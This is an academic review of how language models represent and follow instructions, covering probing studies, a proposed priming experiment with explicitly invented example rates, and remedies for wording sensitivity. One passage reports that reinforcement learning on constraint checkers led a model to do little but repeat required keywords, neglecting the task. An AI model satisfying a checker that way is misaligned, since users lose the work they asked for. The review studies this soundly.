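Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the encoding early because the model forms it before reading the query. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They gave Gemma 3 models a series of question-and-answer examples and copied the states at the tokens that every example shares: "Q", "A", the colons and the line break. They then inserted each state at the same place in a prompt without examples.

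On most tasks, the state at the last colon, just before the answer, made the model perform the task, while states from the other tokens had almost no effect. Yet a probe could classify which of 14 tasks the examples showed from nearly all of those other states. The probe also did well on a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary don't fully explain its success.

The two findings can both be true, because the studies used different prompts and different measures. An instruction states the whole task before the query, so the model can encode the task before reaching the query, whereas a series of examples never states the task. Li and colleagues counted only exact answers, so moving the right answer from 50th place to fifth would leave their score at zero but raise the reciprocal rank by 0.18. An early state with a modest influence could therefore count as a success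 in one study and a failure in the other.

Some of their other results also point to a mixture. Inserting the state from the colon after "Q" at the final colon partly restored the task, even though the model had formed that state before reading the query. The model may encode a task weakly early on and strengthen the encoding when the answer is due. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same model on the same tasks, presented both as instructions and as examples, and count exact answers at every position.

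How long a restored task lasts matters more for constraints, because a state that faded after the first word couldn't enforce a length limit. The model would have to form the state again or keep attending to the instruction. When the answer consisted of several different subtasks, inserting the state from the last colon made the models perform only the first. When the task repeated one operation, the models sometimes continued to the end.

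### Shared words and easy tasks

For each contrastive task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 rephrasings of the instruction and checked them by hand. A linear probe on the state at the end of the instruction identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. This result is consistent with invariance across wordings, but it may not be strong evidence for it.

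The rephrasings probably share too much vocabulary to show that the probe detects more than wording. Almost any rewording of "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color" will mention animals and colours. A classifier that only counted words could identify the task from those, so the probe needs to beat that baseline. Testing the probe on unseen rephrasings doesn't help if they contain the same words. The contrastive pairs keep the query constant but change the key words of the instruction, such as "antonym" and "comparative", so word counts could distinguish them too.

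The team's plots of the states are even weaker evidence. The team made them with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the task labels to find the axes that best separate the groups. With 2,000 or more numbers in each state and at most 1,600 rephrasings, this method can separate groups even if the labels are arbitrary. The probe avoids this particular problem because the team tested it on separate data.

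*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) removes a different confound in its study of robots that follow written commands. Each of its 256 scenes has two or more instructions about different objects, and the first camera image is pixel-identical across those instructions. Any difference in the model's state must therefore come from the instruction, but it could reflect the words that identify the object rather than an abstract encoding of the goal.

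Held-out wordings would be more informative if they also used different vocabulary. For example, researchers could train a probe on instructions that contain "antonym" and test it on ones that ask for a word with the opposite meaning. Zeng and Wang (2026) ran a similar test for a hidden rule in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Their models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf", and the correct answers reversed without warning. They tested whether a probe could identify the current rule under conditions it hadn't been trained on.

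Zeng and Wang also measured parallelism, or whether a change of rule moves the state in the same direction under different conditions. For a word limit, the measure could be

$$\cos\big(h_{\text{exactly}} - h_{\text{at most}},\; h_{\text{no more or fewer}} - h_{\text{no more}}\big)$$

Here each *h* is the state after one wording of an eight-word limit, and in both pairs the requirement changes from exactly eight words to at most eight. A value near 1 would mean that this change affects the state in the same way in both pairs. A shared direction might still have no effect on the model's behaviour, so it would also need a causal test. In Zeng and Wang's experiment, training that encouraged such a geometry in the higher layers made models 2.7 times as likely to infer the rule, which suggests that the geometry can matter for behaviour.

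Translation removes most of the shared words. The concept-vector experiment used different languages to test examples this way, but not instructions. Translated instructions would probably be a demanding test, because how well a model follows an instruction can depend on the language. *Imperative Interference* (2026) scored how well models followed the same instructions in four languages. Claude Haiku's average score fell from 0.85 in English to 0.74 in Spanish, while DeepSeek's fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. Scores for individual instructions varied much more between languages. Haiku followed one instruction perfectly in English and not at all in Mandarin, but followed another better in Mandarin than in English.

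Nearly all the evidence from inside models concerns how they represent which task to perform, rather than constraints on how to answer. Dong and colleagues trained a probe at the end of prompts that contained constraints, but it predicted whether the model would comply, not what the constraint required. The closest evidence of how a model represents a constraint comes from Yang and colleagues, who found attention heads whose outputs corresponded to "Python" and amplified them while a model was writing JavaScript. The model switched to Python 90% of the time at a moderate strength, but only repeated the word "Python" at a higher one.

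This shows that such heads can influence a whole answer, but a programming language is an easy case because a single word names it and its code looks distinctive from the first line. No single word names the instruction "exactly eight words". A head whose output corresponded to "eight" could be equally useful for following an exact limit, a maximum or a request for eight examples.

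## Building a priming experiment for instructions

No published study appears to have tested whether one instruction primes how a model reads another. The structural priming experiments used descriptive sentences, and the experiments on instructions compared wordings or internal states. A direct test would give a model an instruction with one clear reading, then an ambiguous instruction. If the first changes how the model reads the second, even when they share almost no words, the model has probably encoded more than the first instruction's wording.

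### The closest published experiments

Two experiments come close to a priming experiment for instructions because they primed an interpretation. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT gave associations for words such as "post", which can mean mail or a job. When an earlier sentence had used the word in one sense, 53% of the associations matched that sense, compared with 19% without such a sentence. But the priming sentence contained the ambiguous word itself.

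*Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2026) used sentences like "Fewer than three of the circles are red". This is literally true if no circle is red, but people usually take it to mean that some are. Each prime came with verbal descriptions of two pictures, and the only picture that fitted the sentence showed the case people tend to ignore. The target then tested whether the model would accept such a case again. An instruction experiment could work the same way, with a prime that forces one reading and a target that allows two.

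Research on successive instructions has addressed other questions. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier tasks in a conversation can lower performance on a different task later. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) examined how phrases like "This is urgent" change which directive a model prioritizes. The word "priming" can also cause confusion, since *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) uses it for the effect of a worked example in the prompt.

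### Obedience as a confound

Instructions complicate priming experiments because, unlike descriptive sentences such as "The woman gave the man the book", they may still be in force when the next instruction arrives. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words". A short answer to the next question would follow the first instruction, but after the second it might be priming. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026), a time period set in one turn is supposed to apply to later questions, so carrying it over is correct.

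One solution is to withdraw the first instruction. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, had users ask for several extra, empty functions in a Python program and later withdraw one request. Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of programs with two requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models never did so in about 600 programs each. However, the other requests stayed in force, so a model given eight requests still had to write seven similar functions and may have lost track of which one to omit. The experiment also tested only whether an old requirement persisted, not how the model read a new one.

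Reminding a model that an instruction has been withdrawn can make the model more likely to follow it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in conversations where users added and withdrew formatting rules. The model's answers still followed 13.0% of withdrawn rules on average, counting only rules it would rarely follow by chance. This rate was 14.8% with a reminder listing only the current rules, and 38.0% when the reminder also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. A note cancelling the prime can therefore affect the model's response, so every prime in an experiment should carry the same note.

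An instruction with an explicit limit on its scope, such as "For this message only", doesn't need to be cancelled. To check that readers understand the limit, researchers could borrow a question from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026): would the instruction still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later? They could drop any prime for which people answer "yes".

Another option is to quote the prime as something a different user wrote to a different system. The model then has no reason to carry it out, and it writes no answer that could influence its next answer. But a model may process a quoted instruction less thoroughly than one addressed to it, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence against priming.

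An ambiguous target helps because the model complies under either reading. This doesn't remove the problem on its own, since a model could still treat the earlier request as a sign of what the user likes. That is less likely if the prime and the target have different requirements. For example, if the prime asks for French and the target asks for capitals, a model that obeyed the prime would write French.

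Psychologists use instructions that are not yet in force to separate obedience from automatic carry-over. *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)* describes a design in which a participant might learn to press the left key for "Y" but, before that rule takes effect, have to press the right key to move past every letter. People are slower and less accurate when that key conflicts with the pending rule. Longman, Liefooghe and Verbruggen (2019), in *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?*, found the effect even when the rule named a category and the test used new members of it. The effect was much smaller when the pending rule called for a related but different response. Researchers could similarly give a model a rule that takes effect at the user's third message and put an ambiguous target in the second.

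### One design worked through

Suppose the target is "Write a line about cats and a line about dogs in capitals". The phrase "in capitals" applies to both lines on the wide reading and only to the line about dogs on the narrow reading. Each prime allows only one of these readings.

| Words | Wide prime | Narrow prime |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the target | Write a line about horses and a line about sheep, both in capitals | Write a line about horses and a line about sheep, only the second in capitals |
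| Different from the target | Give one fact on rivers and one fact on lakes, each translated into French | Give one fact on rivers and one fact on lakes, the latter translated into French |

The different-word primes share only "and" with the target. All four primes have one comma because models can copy punctuation, and this copying reversed the simple comparison in Ding's garden-path experiment. Each prime appears as a quotation from another user, and each trial starts a new conversation.

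A program can classify an answer as wide if both lines are in capitals and as narrow if only the second is. It should count other answers separately, including those with no capitals, those with both versions and requests for clarification. Dropping these answers could create a false effect if one prime led to more of them than the other.

The two readings also overlap, because an answer entirely in capitals fits both. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) warns of a similar problem with sentences in which one reading entails the other. The overlap matters less here because models rarely write in capitals unprompted. When Varshney and Yadav measured how often a model's unconstrained answers met each of their rules by chance, the rate for capitals was below 5%. The same check would show whether another requirement is suitable.

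The following rates of wide readings are invented.

| Words | After the wide prime | After the narrow prime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Shared | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

The 14-point difference is the abstract effect, which repeated content words can't explain. With shared words the effect is 35 points, so the lexical boost is 35 − 14 = 21 points. The boost also appears in the odds. The wide prime multiplies the odds of a wide reading by about 1.8 with different words and by 4.5 with shared words.

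This boost is harder to interpret than the human one. A model that wrongly treated the quoted prime as still in force would write more capitals after the wide shared-word prime than after the narrow one. Some of the 21 points could therefore come from the model obeying the prime, though obedience is much less likely to explain the 14 points.

A baseline would show whether the wide prime raises the rate, the narrow prime lowers it, or both. Gupta and colleagues compared performance with and without earlier conversation. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) instead compares two kinds of history, so the presence of earlier text alone can't explain the difference. For the same reason, the baseline here should be an unrelated quoted instruction of similar length. Zhu used this type of control when testing a note reminding the model of a withdrawn request. The note lowered the rate of unwanted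 functions from 13.5% to 8.7%, while the rate with an irrelevant note of nearly the same length was 14.0%.

### Separating the requirement from words and structure

The wide and narrow primes use different words to show which reading is meant, such as "each" and "the latter". A model might have learned only that "each" tends to precede uniform formatting. To test this, researchers could use a narrow prime that contains "each": "Give one fact on each of these, a river and a lake, with the latter translated into French". If this prime still increased wide readings, the model would be responding to the word "each" rather than to what the instruction requires.

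Even if the prime and target share no words, a priming effect could come from sentence structure. The target is ambiguous because "in capitals" can attach to the second noun phrase or to the whole pair. A model might reuse the prime's attachment without encoding the requirement. The experiment therefore also needs primes that express the same requirements with a different structure, such as "Give one fact on rivers and one fact on lakes. French is the language for both" and "Give one fact on rivers and one fact on lakes. French is the language for the latter". An effect that still appeared with these primes would be better evidence that the model represents the requirement abstractly.

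Another control is a description with the same structure as the original primes, such as "She wrote a letter and a poem, both in French". If descriptions prime the target as strongly as instructions do, the experiment has shown ordinary structural priming with an instruction as the target.

### How many outputs and wordings

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent outputs needed in each condition is approximately

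$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 0.62 and 0.48, this is 7.84 × (0.2356 + 0.2496) / 0.0196, or about 195. The 21-point boost needs about 163 per condition. Its larger size lowers the number needed, but it also combines the random variation of four rates instead of two, which raises it. A smaller difference, such as 55% versus 48%, would need about 800. That is about the size of the priming that Pucci and colleagues found in generated text.

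Sampling 195 answers to one prompt wouldn't be enough, because they would show only how the model treats that prompt. Suppose researchers take ten answers for each target, and answers for the same target have a correlation of 0.2. They would then need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers, or 546 answers from about 55 targets. Using the same targets in every condition would cancel some of the variation between targets, but the size of the priming effect may still vary from target to target.

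The primes are also a sample, so if every wide prime contained "both", the result might hold only for "both". Sinclair and colleagues paired each target with ten primes, and Ding calculated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the primes and targets independently. An instruction experiment should do the same and vary the requirement, the topics and the words that settle the reading. Tanaka and colleagues treated each random seed as a participant, but they also gave each seed a different selection of items. Changing only the seed would redraw the model's random choices for the same items.

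### Measuring the reading

Where a model's probabilities are available, researchers can score prepared answers instead of sampling new ones. For example, they could compare "CATS SLEEP ALL DAY. DOGS LOVE WALKS." with "Cats sleep all day. DOGS LOVE WALKS." Given a prime and the target, the preference for the wide reading is

$$W(\text{prime}) = \log P(\text{wide answer} \mid \text{prime, target}) - \log P(\text{narrow answer} \mid \text{prime, target})$$

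The priming effect is *W* after the wide prime minus *W* after the narrow prime. The answers are the same in both cases, so a model's general bias against writing capitals cancels out. The score should cover the whole answer, since a model that ignored the capitals would also write the first line normally. Using several pairs of answers makes the result less likely to depend on one odd sentence.

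Asking the model whether "in capitals" covers one line or both is less reliable than measuring probabilities directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, researchers can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or they can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Direct probabilities nearly always gave better results, and the two approaches agreed less as the question moved further from predicting a word.

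Hu and Levy conclude that failure on prompted judgments doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model also has to report what it knows. Current models may be much better at reporting, but the question still tests that ability, and here it would also draw attention to the ambiguity. Sampled answers don't have this problem, since writing the two lines is the behaviour of interest.

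Researchers can't get word probabilities from many closed models. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models. With such models, researchers have to count sampled answers instead, so the sample sizes above matter in practice.

Results may differ between base and instruction-tuned models. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had models classify words such as "tiger" as living or nonliving and repeated each word after 1 to 15 others. Repetition made the right answer more probable in all seven base models, whatever the distance. The effect was generally weaker in the eight instruction-tuned models, faded with distance in most of them and reversed in two. An instruction experiment should therefore start with the target directly after the prime, then vary the distance, and test statistically for effects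 in either direction.

The tuned models in that experiment also received their usual chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, while the base models did not. Some of the difference between the tuned and base models could therefore come from the template rather than the tuning. Running the tuned models with and without the template would help separate the two effects, although input without it is unfamiliar to a tuned model.

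A model that reasons visibly before answering may write that the request is ambiguous and deliberately use the quoted instruction as a clue. The written reasoning then also affects the answer. The main test should therefore turn reasoning off where possible, and a second run with reasoning on could show whether it removes the priming effect or adds to it.

Targets also need baseline scores that a prime can change. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-3-27B was right on 95.6% to 97.2% of the targets after every type of prime and in the baseline, so a prime could hardly have raised the score. Similarly, the cats-and-dogs request is a poor target if nearly every answer to it is wide, however ambiguous the request looks. Researchers could keep targets that get 30% to 70% wide readings in a pilot and then collect new baseline answers, because some targets will have landed in that range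 by chance.

Researchers should also write new items, since a model may have seen published examples of ambiguity along with their explanations. Hu and Levy reduced this risk by adding sentences from news articles that were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

Human readers who don't know which answers the researchers expect should check that the primes are clear and the targets ambiguous. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), people who received feedback that didn't match their instruction reinterpreted the instruction to fit the feedback. Judging one item can also prime a reader's judgment of later ones, so each person should judge only a few items, in random order.

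### What each result would mean

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| An effect with different words that survives a change of sentence structure | An abstract encoding |
| An effect with different words, but only when prime and target have the same structure | Abstract sentence structure, not an abstract requirement |
| An effect with shared words only | A surface account, unless obedience explains it |
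| More wide readings after any prime that contains "each" | A surface account |
| No effect, or nearly all answers wide or nearly all narrow | Neither |
| An effect only when the model is asked about the instruction | Neither |

A lexical boost doesn't decide between the accounts, because a model could encode the requirement abstractly and also respond to repeated words. Finding no priming is uninformative even with good targets, because a model that follows instructions well should finish one instruction before starting the next. It could encode the prime perfectly without the prime affecting its response to the target.

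Researchers should record their predictions before collecting data. With several primes, measures and models, some comparison is likely to favour either account by chance.

### Locating the effect inside the model

If the experiment finds an effect, activation patching could show which internal state carries it. The wide and narrow versions of the different-word primes both end in "translated into French", so the model's states for these words can differ only because "each" or "the latter" came before them. These words are also close to the end of the instruction, where instruction vectors occur.

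Researchers would run the model on the narrow prime, replace its states for "translated into French" with those from the wide prime, and then present the target. If the share of wide readings rose from 48% to 58%, the replaced states would account for 10 of the 14 points. If the answers changed instead when researchers replaced the states of "the latter" with those of "each" and kept the original states of the final words, the model's reading of the target would depend directly on the distinguishing word. That would fit a surface account better, though the state for "each" could also contain the requirement.

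The replacement has to separate these routes. To do this, Ding recomputed the rest of the prime after the change but let the target use the new states only at the chosen words. Ding also began the replacement at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing only the upper half of the layers had no effect, which means that the models had used lower layers when processing later text. An experiment that patched only one late layer could miss the effect.

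To test whether the replacement itself disturbs the model, researchers would replace a state with one from another narrow prime, which should change little. The most important control uses states from primes with different words and structures. These states also carry unrelated content, so researchers would compare a wide donor with a narrow donor that has the same content. If the wide donor produces more wide readings than the narrow donor, regardless of wording, the state meets all three tests of abstract encoding.

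## Attempts to make instruction following less dependent on wording

Developers can try to make a model less dependent on wording without knowing how it encodes instructions. Researchers have tested some remedies on reworded instructions, but others are only inferred from experiments on questions or statements.

### Training on varied wordings

If a model relies on surface patterns because its training instructions look alike, more varied instructions should help. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) reports that models can learn to associate a subject area with the sequences of parts of speech common in it, and that this association sometimes overrides what a prompt means. The paper therefore recommends varying the syntax within each subject area of the training data.

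Some evidence for this advice comes from OpenVLA, the robot model that did much worse with paraphrased commands. Li and colleagues compared it with a version trained on varied commands, over 250 trials per condition.

| Change to the command | Success of the original model | Success after training on varied commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| Substituted words | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| New sentence structure | 37.6% | 79.2% |
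| Typing errors and changed capitals | 56.8% | 74.8% |

The original model's score fell by 48 percentage points when the sentence structure was new, over three times as much as when words were substituted. After the training, none of the remaining drops was statistically reliable. The trained model also handled a change of register, a type of rewording left out of its training.

The training varied words and structure together, so the results can't isolate the effect of syntax. The test also measures only invariance, and a robot that ignored its commands would be invariant too.

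Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on variants of IFEval prompts, using a larger model's answers that had passed the checks. The share of ten-prompt groups in which the model passed every prompt rose steadily to above 45%, while the same number of training steps on general instructions lowered this share slightly. But the training and test prompts both came from IFEval, and the team had removed only exact duplicates, so the model trained on prompts closely related to those in the test. Some variants also added or changed constraints, so the gain cannot be attributed to rewording alone.

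An older result has a similar weakness. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) studied a model that turns texts into vectors. It reported that training on 300 extra datasets with varied instructions narrowed the performance gap between the best and worst of five paraphrases of an instruction. Those datasets added new tasks as well as new wordings, so the new wordings alone may not explain the improvement.

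### Training on more constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many much smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of this gap, but the team also deliberately chose difficult constraints.

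They then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that checked each constraint to supply the reward. The training used IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. *VerIF* (2025) trained on only five types of constraint and also found gains on types outside the training set. Models can evidently learn something more general than the specific constraints they are trained on.

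It is less clear how general the learned skill is. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on numbers outside the range used in IFEval, for instance limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test had 1 to 20. This model did consistently worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range, while a model trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did about as well as the latter or better. Part of what the first model learned was apparently specific to the numbers in its training.

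The training also made models prioritize the constraint over the task. One model, given a word problem about the price of flowers and a list of required keywords, did little except repeat the keywords. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for overall quality brought this score to 31.6, but that model scored only 30% on IFBench. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the extra reward may not fully explain the differences in scores.

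IFBench therefore provides good evidence of how well models follow new requirements, but hardly any of how well they handle new wordings of the same requirement. A model could learn to follow fifty constraints, each phrased one way, and still fail when a user phrases them differently.

### Merging two models

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, tried to improve instruction following in a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it answers, without training it further. They took the difference in weights between an instruction-tuned model and its base model, adjusted it, and added it to the reasoning model, which came from the same family. The adjustment removed changes that would disturb the markers around the model's thinking. It also strengthened changes to the attention heads that attended to the instruction while the model wrote the parts of the answer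 governed by that instruction.

One test of sensitivity to wording used 200 IFEval prompts and three GPT-4o paraphrases of each. Its robustness ratio is accuracy on the 600 paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Original prompts | Paraphrases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 65.71% | 64.16% | 0.98 |
| Reasoning | 57.86% | 50.85% | 0.88 |
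| Merged | 61.29% | 61.81% | 1.01 |

Merging removed the reasoning model's loss under paraphrase, but the ratio is a weak measure of invariance because it compares averages. A model that passed half of the prompts only in their original wording and the other half only when paraphrased would also have a ratio of 1. The instruction-tuned model had a lower ratio but was more accurate on both sets. Huang and colleagues had tuned the merge on instructions from IFEval, which favours the merged model here. On IFBench, merging raised the reasoning model's score only from 17.7% to 19.4%, while the instruction-tuned model scored 27.9%.

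### Reasoning before answering

In that table, the model that reasons before answering lost the most from paraphrasing. This counts somewhat against the idea that reasoning makes wording matter less, although the two original models also differ in their training.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided that problem by testing the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Across five sizes, reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts passed by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Although these net changes were small, 10% to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

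Reasoning improved performance on five types of constraint that require planning, such as the total number of words or how often a letter appears (+5.3 points on average). It hurt performance on nine types that require precision throughout, such as using no commas or only lowercase letters (−8.5 points). Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the grouping itself partly produced the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in all four models of another family, Hunyuan, where scores rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning constraints and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 on precision constraints.

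Much of the harm to precision is explained by longer answers. Final answers were longer on average with reasoning on, which left more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Bans on particular words belonged to neither group. The effect of reasoning on them varied by model size, so its large benefit in the Taboo experiment may not be typical.

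Reasoning could still help a model follow unusual wordings by letting it restate them in familiar terms. For example, a model might restate "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" as "exactly eight words" and then follow that version. It would have to encode the original well enough to translate it, even if that encoding could not control the answer directly.

No published experiment appears to have tested this on instructions. Senthil Kumar found that the passage most relevant to a constraint usually came in the first third of the model's reasoning, which is consistent with models restating the constraint first. But on planning constraints, relevance barely correlated with success (about 0.02), and the study did not vary the wording. Dong and colleagues read some of the reasoning in their own experiment and thought it helped models infer what the user wanted, which is suggestive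 but informal evidence.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) provides a partial test, for questions. It fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question in their own words, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. The paper then measured how much accuracy varied across three wordings of each question. On general-knowledge questions, the average standard deviation fell from 22 to 16 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16 to 14 for Mistral-7B and from 13.9 to 13.2 for Qwen3-4B.

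The gain for Llama is probably inflated, because Choi had selected questions on which Llama was inconsistent, and almost any change to the model might have made its answers look more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, and Mistral became slightly less consistent. Choi also compared the tuned models only with the originals, not with models tuned on the same questions without the restating step.

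Researchers could ask a model to restate several wordings of an instruction, then put each restatement in a new prompt with reasoning turned off. If compliance then varied less across the original wordings, the restatements themselves would be helping, since the model could not reason any further.

### What users can do

The matched wordings of Zhan and colleagues directly support the advice to word instructions positively, but a positive sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly as "Avoid using", and some double negatives did no harm. For an exact length, a good choice is "Answer using exactly eight words", which is short and puts the number early. For other constraints, users would have to try a few wordings on the model they use.

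Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming a word, but this is untested. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because replacing the forbidden name with a description made almost no difference in Ramnauth and Scassellati's white-bear experiment. Banning all cities also forbids words that the user may want. When a word must never appear, blocking it in software is the better-tested option.

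The advice to delete a superseded instruction instead of correcting it rests mostly on an analogy with Ding's corrected statements. Varshney and Yadav used instructions, and their reminder that listed withdrawn rules gives a reason not to repeat an old rule. But they left the original instruction in the conversation, so their work doesn't show what effect deleting it would have had.

Some indirect evidence also supports keeping prompts free of unnecessary constraints. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved, identified five features of its successful answer, such as its length and method, and added them to the prompt as constraints. The model's earlier answer had already met all five constraints, yet the model now failed some of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of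 the tasks on average, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%.

Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since a second attempt can fail by chance or because the prompt is longer. Qi and colleagues checked this on mathematics by lengthening the task without adding constraints. Six models then solved 93% to 98% of the problems again, compared with 87% to 91% with the constraints. The difference is modest, and it was measured with constraints that agree with the answer. A superseded instruction conflicts with the current one, so it could cause more failures, but this experiment didn't test that.

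Where a program can check the constraint, users can also generate several answers and keep one that passes. This makes the result less dependent on wording without changing the model. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, given three attempts per prompt, passed every prompt in more groups of related prompts than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did with one attempt. The benefit levelled off at about 12 attempts.

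### Scores that show the effect of wording

A developer can't tell whether any of these remedies has worked from a score based on one wording. Zhan and colleagues propose reporting the mean and the worst compliance over a declared set of wordings *F*. If *C*<sub>f</sub> is compliance under wording *f*, these are

$$C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} C_f \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = \min_{f \in F} C_f$$

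The mean score across phrasings estimates how well a model follows a constraint when users word it differently, provided that the phrasings tested resemble what users write. The worst score can reveal a poor result on one phrasing that is lost in the mean. It matters most when a single failure would be serious or when the developer doesn't control the phrasing.

The mean and worst scores both depend heavily on the set of wordings. For the first six wordings in the exact-count experiment, the eleven models have a mean of 42.5% and a worst score of 28.9%. For the six in the second run, two of which are the same, the mean is 32.0% and the worst score is 18.7%. The scores fell because the wordings changed, not because the models got worse. Unless developers declare which wordings they use, one could raise the worst score by leaving out an awkward wording, and two developers' scores would not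 be comparable.

An alternative is to search for wordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to paraphrase questions, using feedback from the model that answers them. It counts an error only if another model judges the paraphrase equivalent to the original. This kind of search can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but it also rewards paraphrases that change the meaning if the judge wrongly accepts them. In the robot research, a language model accepted faulty paraphrases, which shows that this risk is serious.

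The most obvious drawback of using several wordings is the extra output. Six wordings need six times as many answers as one, and the groups of ten that Dong and colleagues used need ten times as many. Someone also has to check that the wordings are equivalent.

A model's score on its worst wording is biased downwards, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Suppose a model complies exactly half of the time under all six wordings, and each score comes from 300 independent answers. The lowest of the six scores would still average about 46%. Researchers can remove this bias by using half of the answers to identify the worst wording and the other half to score it, though each score is then noisier.

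Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that most developers report an IFEval score, which combines different tasks and wordings into one number. The matched-wording experiment is too old to show how much wording still matters for the strongest models of late 2026.
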